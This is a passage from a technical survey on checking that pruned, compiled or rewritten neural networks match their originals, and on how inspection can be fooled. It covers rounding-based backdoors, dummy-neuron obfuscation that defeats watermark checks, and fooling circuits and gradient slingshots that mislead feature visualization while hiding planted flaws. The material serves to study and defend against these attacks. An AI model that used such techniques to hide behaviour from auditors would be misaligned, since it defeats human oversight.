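Such proofs were also rare. In 89% of the queries, VeryDiff found a real disagreement on an input where the original network's confidence met the threshold. Some of the pruned networks had dropped from about 75% accuracy to 35%, but others had kept almost all of theirs. In one successful case, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of 20 units agreed at δ = 0.9 with a version that had 10% of its units pruned and was then trained for one more pass through the data. When α,β-CROWN succeeded, its guarantee was never stronger than VeryDiff's. The two matched on three networks, where both proved agreement only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which requires a lead of about 16 and covers very few inputs.

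Retraining after pruning makes proofs harder because it also changes the remaining weights. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21% or 51% of the weights in digit networks and retrained them. VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 ε-equivalence queries and refuted 310, leaving about three quarters unsettled within the two-minute limit. Without the differential zonotope, which tracks the gap between the two networks, it proved 106. On small networks that classify grains of rice, tracking the gap helped less as the total difference in weights grew. It also helped less when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two, probably because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer.

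### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

None of the equivalence verifiers that Teuber and colleagues compared comes with a principled argument that its proofs hold under floating-point rounding, which affects both the verifier's calculations and the network when it runs. Teuber and colleagues left quantized networks out of their evaluation for this reason. Another verifier, Marabou, returned counterexamples on 13 queries for which all the other tools had certified equivalence, which suggests a fault in Marabou.

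The organizers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem. In earlier years, Ladner and colleagues explain, they accepted counterexamples that violated the input constraints by a tiny amount. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. The new rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They allow the output a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organizers also fixed one version of the software that runs the networks, but a counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

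Rounding differences of this size are harmless for most purposes, but an attacker can design a backdoor around them, and a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't rule out such a backdoor.

### Carrying a certificate over to the pruned network

Sometimes the original network has a robustness certificate, a proof that its answer stays correct under every small change to a particular input. Repeating the proof for each pruned version would take a lot of computation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* how a bound on the difference between the two networks can be used to extend the certificate to the pruned one.

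Define the margin m as the output for the correct answer minus the largest output for any other answer. The network is right whenever m is positive. Suppose that, throughout the region, no output of the pruned network differs from the original's by more than τ. As with the top answer's lead over the runner-up, the margin can then shrink by at most twice that amount, so

lowest margin of the pruned network ≥ lowest margin of the original − 2τ

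If the original's certified margin is 1.5 and τ is 0.5, the pruned network's margin is at least 0.5, so it is certified too. If τ is 0.8, the lower bound is −0.1. The pruned network may still be robust, but someone would have to prove it directly. Li and colleagues state the theorem in the opposite direction because they want to verify the pruned network, which takes less compute to verify, and draw a conclusion about the original, but the inequality holds both ways.

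They also derive a formula for τ, which adds up the damage done in each layer:

τ ≤ Σ (product of the sizes of all later pruned layers) × (size of the change in this layer) × (largest activation entering this layer)

The "size" of a layer is the largest total of absolute weights entering any one of its units. Suppose every layer has size 3, inputs are no larger than 1, and pruning changes only the first layer, by 0.1. With three layers, τ is at most 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. With ten layers, the bound is 3⁹ × 0.1, or nearly 2,000, which is too large for any realistic margin. The true difference may be tiny, but the formula multiplies it by the most that each later layer could amplify it. If VeryDiff has proved ε-equivalence on the same region, that ε can also serve as τ. It can be far smaller because VeryDiff tracks the difference between the two networks through their actual weights.

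The image classifier in Li and colleagues' experiments has 96 hidden units, so the method remains unproven at the scale of modern networks. The certificate also covers only its original region. A certificate for slight changes to a clean image would not cover a trigger that strongly changes a patch of pixels.

*MUC-G4* (2025) verifies a compressed network by reusing part of the original network's robustness proof rather than the proof's conclusion. Such a proof often depends on a small set of unit states that together make a counterexample impossible. MUC-G4 checks whether the same sets still rule out counterexamples in the compressed network. They usually did after quantization, which suggests that rounding had left most units in the same states. Pruning changed the unit states more, so the remaining search required more computation.

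### How large a network these methods can handle

The largest pairs that Teuber and colleagues tested have three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million weights. Single-network verification has reached larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmarks for the 2026 competition include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the VGG-16 task is to verify the network's answer for variations of one image, starting with changes to a single pixel. An equivalence proof would also have to handle a second network.

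Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60% of small images correctly. A language model with billions of weights has this harder architecture and is at least ten times larger than VGG-16.

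In 2026 the competition adopted a new format for stating properties, which lets a single property refer to several networks. This removes the need to build a product network by hand and should make it easier to include equivalence problems in future rounds, but it does not reduce the computation needed to solve them. *SimCert* (2026) certifies only with a stated probability that two networks behave similarly. Like any random sample, such a certificate can miss a trigger that is rare enough. *SimCert* also notes that existing differential verifiers can handle most quantization methods, which leave the architecture unchanged, but do not cover every compression scenario.

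### Checking operations instead of behaviour

A compiler or serving program usually keeps the weights and reorganizes the calculation. Equivalence is easier to check in this case, because the two versions should agree by algebra for any weights and inputs. For example, proving that a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c doesn't require a search through unit states.

These checkers work on the computation graph, a diagram whose nodes are operations such as "multiply these matrices" and whose links show where each result goes. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) compares a model's original graph with a version that splits the work across several machines. The checker puts both into an e-graph, a structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It then applies algebraic rules and merges groups until no rule adds anything new. If the final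 outputs are in the same group, the two graphs are equivalent. The guarantee doesn't cover numerical error or hardware faults.

Such rules take expert work to write, and they transfer poorly between programs that organize the same model differently. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built a checker called Emerge that finds the rules itself. They used it to compare language models in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of reference implementations, with the same models in vLLM, a program for running them quickly. Emerge proceeds as follows:

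1. It matches the inputs and stored weights of the two versions, allowing for differences in layout such as a matrix stored on its side.
2. It runs both versions and looks for intermediate results with matching values, which may be points where the calculations coincide.
3. For each candidate pair, it looks for a general rule that would explain the match. One such rule states that two differently named matrix operations give the same result once a matrix is transposed.
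4. It tries to prove the rule with an automatic logic solver, and tests it on random inputs if the operation is too complex for the solver.
5. It merges the matching groups and repeats the process until the final outputs coincide or it reaches a limit.

The check took 11 seconds for a version of GPT-2 with 70 million weights and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones, which developers confirmed. One of the new bugs closely resembles a hidden mechanism, although nobody planted it. vLLM lacked an adjustment that the model Qwen1 applies to long inputs, so the two versions diverged only when an input exceeded the model's basic context window, and tests on short prompts would have missed the bug.

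Emerge's verdict of "equivalent" is weaker than a complete proof because it may depend on rules that have only passed random tests. One of these rules covers vLLM's operation for attention, a central part of every transformer. The solver cannot analyze the inner workings of that operation. If someone had made such an operation behave differently on rare inputs, random tests would probably miss it. Zhan and colleagues label each rule as proved or tested, so a reviewer can see which rules lack a proof. Emerge also missed three bugs, two of which were in branches of the program that the chosen inputs never activated.

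Graph checkers can't certify pruning, because no rule of algebra makes a matrix equal to the same matrix with some entries set to zero. Whether the pruned network agrees with the original depends on the particular numbers and inputs, so checking it requires the hard search that differential verifiers attempt. A pass from Emerge also doesn't show that the weights are unchanged. By default it treats values as matching within a tolerance of 0.01, so it might miss small alterations to the weights. An exact comparison of the two weight files would catch these and takes little compute.

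If an engineer prunes a language model and then compiles it, each step needs its own evidence of equivalence. A graph checker can compare the pruned model before and after compilation, with the same weights in both versions. The evaluator still has to rely on tests to check the pruning in a model that large.

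## Checking a rewrite that preserves the function exactly

Some changes to a network's weights, unlike pruning, follow an algebraic rule that guarantees the same output on every input. An auditor can then check the algebra instead of searching for inputs where the outputs differ. But a tool that would have flagged a mechanism in the original network may miss it in the rewritten one, because the weights and activations may look entirely different.

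### One unit rewritten in four ways

A network with a single unit, 3·ReLU(2x − 1), outputs 3 at x = 1. Every version in the table computes the same function.

| Rewrite | Result | Why the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the unit | 0.3·ReLU(20x − 10) | Incoming weights and bias grow tenfold, and the outgoing weight shrinks tenfold |
| Split the unit | 1·ReLU(2x − 1) + 2·ReLU(2x − 1) | The outgoing weights add up to 3 |
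| Add a cancelling pair | 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5·ReLU(7x + 4) − 5·ReLU(7x + 4) | The added outgoing weights sum to zero |
| Permute the units | The same terms in any order | The order of addition doesn't matter |

A permutation changes only the order of the units in a layer, and each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten units. As Kozyra and Bronstein note in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), these counts multiply across layers, so two layers of ten units have about 13 trillion equivalent arrangements.

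Rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. Other kinds of unit may lack this property. For example, GPT-2 uses GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and rescaling their incoming weights by a factor of ten changes the function. For units that output a sine wave, the bias can be shifted by a whole period without changing the output.

Splitting and cancelling both add dummy neurons. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* that the simplest dummy neurons, whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, are easy to find. But the units in a split or cancelling group can have ordinary-looking weights, and rescaling each unit by a different amount hides that they belong together.

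A cancelling pair leaves the output unchanged only while both halves are present. At x = 1, the halves contribute 5 × 11 = 55 and −55. Deleting the negative half raises the output from 3 to 58, and deleting the positive half lowers it to −52. A later section explains how an attacker can use this to make pruning expose a chosen behaviour.

Rescaling can also change which unit a pruning tool deletes. Suppose the network is 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 1·ReLU(x), which outputs 4 at x = 1. A tool that deletes the unit with the smallest outgoing weight removes the second unit, leaving an output of 3. If the first unit is rewritten as the equivalent 0.3·ReLU(20x − 10) before pruning, the tool removes that unit instead, leaving an output of 1.

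Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives a score that rescaling doesn't change, since 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 are both 6. But splitting a unit divides its score between two units, and each unit in the cancelling pair scores 7 × 5 = 35, the highest in the network, even though the pair has no effect on the output.

### Rotating an internal basis

Transformers allow another exact rewrite. A transformer carries its intermediate results from layer to layer as a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the list and writes to it through matrix multiplication. An engineer can rotate the list, as if turning the axes of a graph, and adjust the matrices to match.

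Suppose the list is (3, 4) and a later layer reads it with weights (2, 1), which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. One rotation turns the list into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), and the result is still 10. The second number has dropped from 4 to 0, although the model computes the same thing. A layer of ReLU units doesn't allow this rotation, because ReLU acts on each number separately.

Two compression methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, apply such rotations to language models. The model's normalization method determines which rotations are exact. RMSNorm divides the list by its root-mean-square size, which no rotation changes. LayerNorm first subtracts the average, so only rotations that preserve the average are exact.

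In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied 25 rotations to five small language models and checked on test prompts that the models still chose the same tokens. Karasan then repeated a measurement called parallel analysis, which estimates how many independent directions of variation the activations contain. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately and counts the directions that vary more in the real data than in the shuffled data. If all the variation lies along one coordinate, shuffling doesn't reduce it, and the count is zero. If a rotation spreads the same variation over three coordinates, shuffling removes the correlation between them, and with enough data the count is one.

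In a controlled test on four of the models, rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages. Karasan also used the count to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, rotation reversed 26% of these decisions, while new random shuffles without a rotation reversed none. Scores based on dot products between activations changed by less than 0.0000001 and distinguished passages with the evidence from those without it about as well.

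Dot products also help an auditor recognize a rotation. If the dot product of every pair of activation vectors is the same in both models, some rotation turns one set of vectors into the other. This test covers only the inputs the auditor ran, so the auditor still has to check the matrices to prove that the rewrite is exact for every input.

### Programs that read weights

Some researchers train programs, called weight readers, to classify a network from its weights alone. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far these readers depend on the arrangement of the weights. One experiment used small ReLU networks that each draw one image by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting the image's value there. The readers had to identify which of six shapes each network draws.

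A reader that used summary statistics of the weights correctly identified 96.7% of 120 test networks. After Cha and colleagues permuted and rescaled the units, it identified 24.2%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. It misidentified 87 networks it had previously identified correctly and corrected none of its earlier errors. The accuracy of a reader designed to ignore the order of the units fell from 96.7% to 20%, so handling permutation alone wasn't enough. A reader that ran each network at 81 points and used only the outputs scored 100% before and after the changes.

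Training on permuted and rescaled copies helped but did not solve the problem. On networks that draw handwritten digits, a reader trained this way scored 66% on the original weights and 55.5% on the rewritten ones. The rewrite changed 38% of its answers, some from wrong to right.

Readers that use activations can have the same weakness. HiddenProbe, a published reader, uses the activations inside networks made of sine units. Shifting the biases by one period changed 7.3% of its answers on 10,000 test networks, though its accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 57.6%. Shifting them by three periods changed 22% of its answers.

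Language models can also read weights from a printed list. Two of them, Astra and Sol, were tested on 60 shape networks, with three answers for each version. Astra scored 88.3% on the original weights and 81.1% on the rewritten ones, and Sol scored 86.7% and 79.4%. These models sometimes give different answers to the same list, so part of the disagreement between versions is random. When Cha and colleagues compared the full range of answers, they couldn't rule out that the models responded to both versions in the same way.

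None of these readers was used to look for a backdoor, but a backdoor detector that relies on similar features of the weights could fail for the same reason.

### How dummy neurons defeated nine watermark checks

Watermarks can be used to test white-box inspection because the right answer is known. The owner of a network hides a message in its weights or activations and later reads it back to prove ownership. In an early scheme by Uchida and colleagues, the owner reads the message by averaging the weights of one layer, multiplying the result by a secret matrix and converting the sign of each number in the product into one bit.

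Yan and colleagues took networks that were each protected by one of nine published watermarking schemes, added dummy neurons, then permuted and rescaled the units. Their attack needed no training data and no knowledge of the watermark. The networks performed exactly as before, and the one with Uchida's watermark stayed at 91.55% accuracy, but verification failed for all nine schemes. Most of the checking programs could not run because the layers had become wider and the secret matrix no longer fitted them.

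Yan and colleagues then had the checkers discard the units with the smallest weights until the layer had the expected size, but the messages mostly remained unreadable. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% extra units pushed the error rate past Yan and colleagues' threshold for counting a watermark as removed. They judged that one scheme, which stores its message in the pattern of pruned connections, would be more robust than the others if its designers handled the change in size.

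The checkers depended on particular weights being in particular positions, and the rewrite had moved, rescaled and diluted those weights. These failures therefore don't show that the dummies had erased the information.

### Restoring a canonical form

An inspector can reverse many of these changes by converting the network to a canonical form. Suppose someone has split the unit from the worked example, added a cancelling pair and rescaled some of the results:

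0.1·ReLU(20x − 10) + 2·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5·ReLU(7x + 4) − 0.5·ReLU(70x + 40)

With one input, a simple normalization rescales every unit so that its weight on x is 1:

2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 35·ReLU(x + 4/7) − 35·ReLU(x + 4/7)

The first two units now have identical incoming weights, and so do the last two. Adding the outgoing weights in each group gives 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0·ReLU(x + 4/7). The inspector deletes the second term, and the first equals 3·ReLU(2x − 1).

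For units with several inputs, Cha and colleagues divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined length, multiply the outgoing weight by that length, and sort the units into a fixed order. This removes the effect of permutation and rescaling, but it doesn't merge duplicate units. With normalized weights, the reader based on summary statistics scored 97.5% on both versions of the shape networks. The inspector has to train the reader on normalized weights too, because they would be an unfamiliar kind of input for a reader trained on raw weights.

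The inspector has to remove dummies from a deep network layer by layer, starting with the first. Dummies in an early layer add arbitrary incoming weights to the units of the next layer, so two dummies in that next layer that began as copies no longer match. They match again once the inspector has removed the earlier dummies.

Yan and colleagues tried this kind of cleaning on their own attack. It removed the dummy neurons, but the error rate stayed above 50% for all nine watermarks. Cleaning can't recover the original scale of the weights because the attacked network contains no record of it. In the worked example, the cleaned unit has weights of 1 and 6, while the original had 2 and 3. The cleaned network is compact and computes the same function, but the watermark readers need the original weights. An inspector who has the original network can use it to restore them.

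### How CANON works

Cleaning is harder in modern image networks, where one layer may feed several later ones and branches split and rejoin. Deleting a unit in one branch can break another branch that expects it. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, built a program called CANON to deal with this. It treats each layer as follows:

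1. It runs the network on a set of probe inputs and groups the units that are active on exactly the same probes.
2. Within each group, it looks for units whose activations are proportional, such as one that is always ten times another, and checks that their weights are proportional too.
3. It adds up the outgoing weights of the proportional units, allowing for their different scales. If the total is close to zero in every later layer that receives them, it deletes the units. Otherwise it merges them into one.
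4. It adjusts every later layer to the new list of units. Where two branches add their results together, it gives both the same list in the same order.

The weight check in the second step matters for hidden behaviour because two units that respond to different rare triggers might both be inactive on every ordinary probe. A program that compared only their activations could wrongly classify them as duplicates.

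CANON doesn't carry these changes across layer normalization or attention, because both mix information from different units. In convolutional layers that process channels in separate groups, it can only make changes within a group. When each channel has its own filter, CANON can rescale channels but not combine them. Every standard transformer block contains attention and normalization, so CANON's results on image networks provide little evidence about language models.

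Jiang and colleagues tested four image networks on handwritten digits, and one of them also on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. In the main experiments, they added dummies equal to 20% or 50% of each layer's units, and they sometimes combined several kinds. CANON recovered all nine watermarks in every test without changing the networks' accuracy, usually in under a minute. It deleted nothing when they ran it on networks without dummies.

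This result depends on having the clean original. Jiang and colleagues counted a watermark as recovered when they could match each cleaned unit to a unit in the original, allowing for differences in order and scale. When they ran the watermark readers directly on the cleaned weights, most still performed near chance. On ResNet-18 with zero-weight dummies, Uchida's reader got 57% of the bits right before cleaning and 58% after, compared with 50% for guessing. One scheme, RIGA, reached 98%. In a milder attack without deliberate permutation or rescaling, Uchida's reader recovered every bit after CANON removed zero-weight or cancelling dummies, but only 58% after CANON merged split units.

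### Using canonical forms to confirm an exact rewrite

CANON works best when the person judging a rewrite also has the original network, which is often the case. The judge can convert both networks to canonical form and compare them. Conversion doesn't change either function, so if the two forms are identical, the networks agree on every input. This requires no search through unit states, and normalizing and sorting even a wide layer takes little computation. But CANON relies on tolerances and a finite set of probes, so a match between its outputs is strong evidence but not complete proof, and the judge should confirm each merge from the weights themselves.

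Rounding usually leaves tiny differences between the two forms. For networks with one hidden layer and inputs between −1 and 1, Cha and colleagues give a bound on how much such differences can matter:

largest output difference ≤ |c − c′| + Σ (|v − v′|·M + |v′|·δ)

The sum runs over all units. c and c′ are the two networks' output biases, v and v′ are a unit's outgoing weights, M is the largest activation the unit could have in the first network, and δ is the total change in its incoming weights and bias. If 3·ReLU(2x − 1) becomes 3.01·ReLU(2.01x − 1), then M is 1 and δ is 0.01, so the output can change by at most 0.01 × 1 + 3.01 × 0.01 = 0.0401, and it changes by exactly that much at x = 1. Cha and colleagues used the bound to show that after they rounded all weights to six digits, the original and rewritten shape networks differed by less than 0.0001 at every point of the image.

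If the two canonical forms don't match, the judge can't conclude that the functions differ. Kozyra and Bronstein distinguish universal symmetries, which hold for every setting of the weights, from accidental ones, which hold only at particular values. Permutation and rescaling are universal in ReLU networks. An accidental equivalence can escape a canonical form built from the universal ones. For example, these four units always add up to −1:

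ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

The first two make x and the last two make −(x + 1). Someone could insert all four and add 1 to the output bias without changing the function. Normalizing and merging would leave them in place, because no two of them have the same incoming weights after rescaling by a positive number. A more thorough canonical form could include a rule for this case, but an attacker might then find an identity that the rule doesn't cover. Cryptographic obfuscation, which a later section discusses, aims for rewrites that no practical inspector could reverse.

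### A language model with renumbered tokens

There is less evidence about language models. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, studied a technique meant to protect users' prompts. They shuffled the numbers that identify tokens and trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, from scratch on the renumbered text. They then compared it with the standard GPT-2-small on unfinished sentences like "John and Mary went to the shops, and John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

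To trace the computation, Florencio and Barton copied activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another and measured how much the answer changed. In both models, information about the names moved to the end of the sentence in the middle and later layers. This was mostly complete by layer 8 in the standard model, but layers 9 to 11 were still changing the result in the obfuscated model. The effects of individual attention heads were also more spread out in the obfuscated model. They concluded that obfuscation makes detailed tracing harder but preserves the broad circuit.

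The experiment provides little evidence about exact rewrites. It covers one small model, one task and eight prompts, and nobody rewrote a trained network. Renumbering the tokens of a trained model, and reordering its table of token vectors to match, would leave every internal activation unchanged. Renumbering before training shouldn't make a systematic difference either, because the table starts random. But the two models learned from different text in separate training runs, which could by itself explain why their heads behave differently.

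It is also puzzling that the same numbered heads, 9.6 and 9.9, dominated in both models in part of the analysis. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect their numbers to match across two separately trained models. A better test would apply an exact rotation or permutation to a finished model and repeat the tracing on both versions.

### Exact rewrites that make a network fragile

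An exact rewrite can also leave a network unable to tolerate later changes to its weights. Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MIMOSANET*, proposed this as a protection against theft. They assumed that a thief would alter the weights slightly to disguise a stolen network, and they wanted any such change to ruin it. Their method splits units into parts with weights of very different sizes and adds pairs of units that have large activations but cancel each other out.

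Large cancelling terms magnify small errors. The pair 10,000·ReLU(x + 1) − 10,000·ReLU(x + 1) contributes nothing, but if noise raises the first outgoing weight by 0.1%, to 10,010, the pair contributes 10·ReLU(x + 1), which could easily overwhelm the rest of the network.

Szentannai and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy and had 32 units in each hidden layer. Random noise of 5% in its weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. After they added between 9 and 72 units, the network gave the same answers as before, but noise of less than 1% reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Accuracy began to fall when the noise reached about 10⁻⁷ of the size of the weights, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers (about 6 × 10⁻⁸). Further training also ruined the network unless it barely changed the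 weights.

Converting weights to the 16-bit format BF16 can change each one by up to 0.4%, so a network built this way could pass every test and then stop working after a routine conversion. Two identical weights round to the same value, so a plain cancelling pair might still cancel, but splitting and rescaling make the halves round differently.

Distillation also went badly in the experiment. Students reached at most 71% accuracy with nine added units and at most 17% with more. However, Szentannai and colleagues trained these students to imitate the network's hidden layers on random inputs. A student trained on the network's final outputs would learn from the same targets as with the original network, because the rewrite leaves those outputs unchanged.

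An evaluator can look for this kind of fragility by adding a little random noise to the weights and checking whether accuracy falls much faster than in comparable networks. Merging proportional units before any rounding should remove much of the problem. Normalizing the incoming weights finds the proportional units within a layer in a single pass, although Szentannai and colleagues argue that finding the fake units would take an impractical search through combinations.

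### Which inspection methods depend on coordinates

Methods that use only a network's outputs don't depend on its internal coordinates, and neither does a search for triggers that follows the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Methods that look inside the network differ in which rewrites change their results. In the table, "same" means that the result doesn't change in exact arithmetic once the inspector accounts for relabeled units. Rotation here applies to the residual stream, and the other rewrites apply to layers of ReLU units.

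| Inspection method | Permute | Rescale | Rotate | Split or add cancelling units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the outputs | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Read weights at fixed positions | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Rank units by outgoing weight | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Reuse a probe fitted to the original's activations | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Compare dot products between activations | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
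| Delete one unit and measure the effect | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |

A linear probe that works on the original network's activations will work equally well after a permutation, rescaling or rotation if its weights are adjusted to undo the change. An inspector can calculate the adjusted weights if the rewrite is known, or train a new probe if it isn't.

More complicated readers may fail to use information that is still present. Cha and colleagues gave one reader the hidden activations of the digit networks in canonical form, together with the outgoing weights and output bias. These were enough to calculate the outputs exactly, but the reader identified only 38.7% of the digits. When they supplied the calculated outputs, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

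Exact rewrites are also a good way to test a scanner before relying on it. An evaluator can permute, rescale and pad a network, confirm that the outputs haven't changed, and run the scanner on both versions. If the result changes, it depended on something other than the network's behaviour. A scanner that labels every network clean would pass this test, so the evaluator should also try it on networks with known backdoors.

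## Looking for added units that mislead an inspector

A rewrite that preserves a network's behaviour only on realistic inputs can change its behaviour on unrealistic ones. This matters for inspection because some interpretability tools help show what a network's parts respond to by feeding it unrealistic inputs. The best-studied case is feature visualization for image classifiers.

### How feature visualization works

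Feature visualization produces an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise, works out how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats this many times. If the final image is full of feathers, the inspector concludes that the unit detects feathers.

A simpler method than generating synthetic pictures is to run the network on many photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most, known as its top images. Both methods show only the unit's strongest responses. Synthetic pictures also look nothing like photographs, so someone can change how the network handles them without affecting its accuracy on ordinary images.

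### Two ways to fake the picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built two rewrites that mislead feature visualization in *Don't trust your eyes*. One adds a "fooling circuit". In a network with one unit that detects feathers and another that detects donuts, the circuit adds a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures, and a new unit that receives both the feather and donut signals. The classifier's output pushes one of these signals far below zero, and a ReLU then sets it to zero. Only the feather signal gets through on a photograph, so the network classifies feathers as before. During visualization, the new unit receives only the donut signal, so the program draws a donut.

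Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit to Inception-V1, an image-recognition network, that made the visualization of every unit in the last layer show the picture of a different unit. With a small change to the circuit, they could also make units display arbitrary images, including the Mona Lisa. The circuit uses a classifier to distinguish photographs from the images that the visualization program produces. This is easy because the program starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph, and the classifier was right on 99.49% of held-out test images. Its occasional mistakes lowered the network's top-1 accuracy (how often its top answer is correct) from 69.146% to 68.744%.

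The other rewrite adds silent units, which no photograph in the training set activates. Visualization usually drives a unit far beyond the activation that any photograph produces, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that switch on only at those extreme levels and pull the picture towards a pattern of the attacker's choice. The toy network's second unit, which does nothing until x passes 10, would similarly mislead a program searching for the x with the highest output. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, silent units made the pictures for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

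Testing on more photographs would not have revealed either rewrite. On 5,878 photographs of objects outside the networks' training categories, the network with silent units always gave the same answer as its original, and the network with the fooling circuit did so for 98.62% of them.

Neither rewrite is exact, because the added parts become active on synthetic pictures. A proper check of the algebra would disprove a supplier's claim that either one was exact. An exact rewrite can still add a dummy neuron with its own picture but no net effect on the output.

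### Changing the top images

Fine-tuning can also manipulate a unit's top images, the photographs that activate it most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned the image classifier AlexNet to change the top images across a whole layer at once while keeping the network's outputs. In the examples they display, other photographs replaced all of a unit's original top five, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, they pushed photographs of goldfish into the top images of many units. The units' synthetic pictures barely changed, so one unit's picture still suggested cats while most of its top images showed goldfish.

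Nanfack and colleagues compared each original unit with all the others in the altered network and found little sign that units' old roles had moved to different units, as they would in a permutation.

They also used the method to hide bias. They fine-tuned AlexNet so that 200 units related to people responded more evenly to photographs of men and women, which made the top images look more balanced. The network's decisions hardly changed. The gap between how often it recognized male and female baseball players was 76.9 percentage points before the rewrite and 73.1 after it. An inspector who relied on the top images could have concluded that the bias had been fixed.

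An inspector could detect the goldfish version by comparing the synthetic picture with the top images, but this check does not catch a later method. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed the synthetic picture and the top images together in several image classifiers, with an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

### Pictures from networks that nobody altered

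Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether feature visualization is reliable on an unmanipulated Inception-V1. If the picture for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity in activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes.

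The pictures scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the network processed a picture of a cat and a photograph of a cat about as differently as it would photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because in most layers, photographs from outside the training categories still resembled others of their own class much more closely than the pictures did.

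The experiment covers only pictures for the last layer of one network. Still, when a check fails because the pictures don't match the photographs, an inspector should not treat that alone as evidence of tampering, since an untampered network can fail the same way.

A theorem in the same work explains why better pictures would not solve the problem. Suppose an inspector knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any other input, the inspector can guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range:

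error ≤ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of interpreting the pictures guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. Two small ReLU networks show why. For x between 0 and 1, let

f₁(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a visualization program could report the same thing for both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so the inspector can't tell from that report whether the activation there is near the top or the bottom of the range.

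Visualization is fully reliable only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. An inspector who knows that the function can't change steeply may be able to tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range, but not its exact value. The argument also applies to looking at the images that activate a unit most, because two units can share the same top ten images and differ on all the others.

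This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that pictures are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and then confirming those hypotheses with other methods.

### Write access and traces

These attacks require access to the weights, but that is hardly a limitation here, because anyone who rewrites a network has that access. One could also object that the attacks leave visible traces. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, though they say they don't know whether this will become realistic.

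The point that these methods leave traces is stronger. The fooling circuit needs a classifier that reads the image directly and feeds into a late layer, which would stand out in a diagram of the network. The original feather and donut units also keep their true pictures. Inspectors can find silent units by looking for units that never activate on real data, although not every such unit is planted. Geirhos and colleagues accept that detection is easy once inspectors know which method to look for, but they expect attackers to adapt.

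An attacker can also mislead an inspector without adding units. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the existing weights so that a visualization program starting from noise would move towards a picture they had chosen. They also penalized changes in activations on real photographs.

The case study is a weapon detector with a planted flaw that makes it classify every assault rifle as harmless. An inspector who visualized the detector's internal "assault rifle" feature and traced its influence on the output would find the flaw. After the rewrite, visualizing the same feature produced a picture of a penguin, though the feature still distinguished rifles from other images perfectly. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell from 99.3% to 98.0%.

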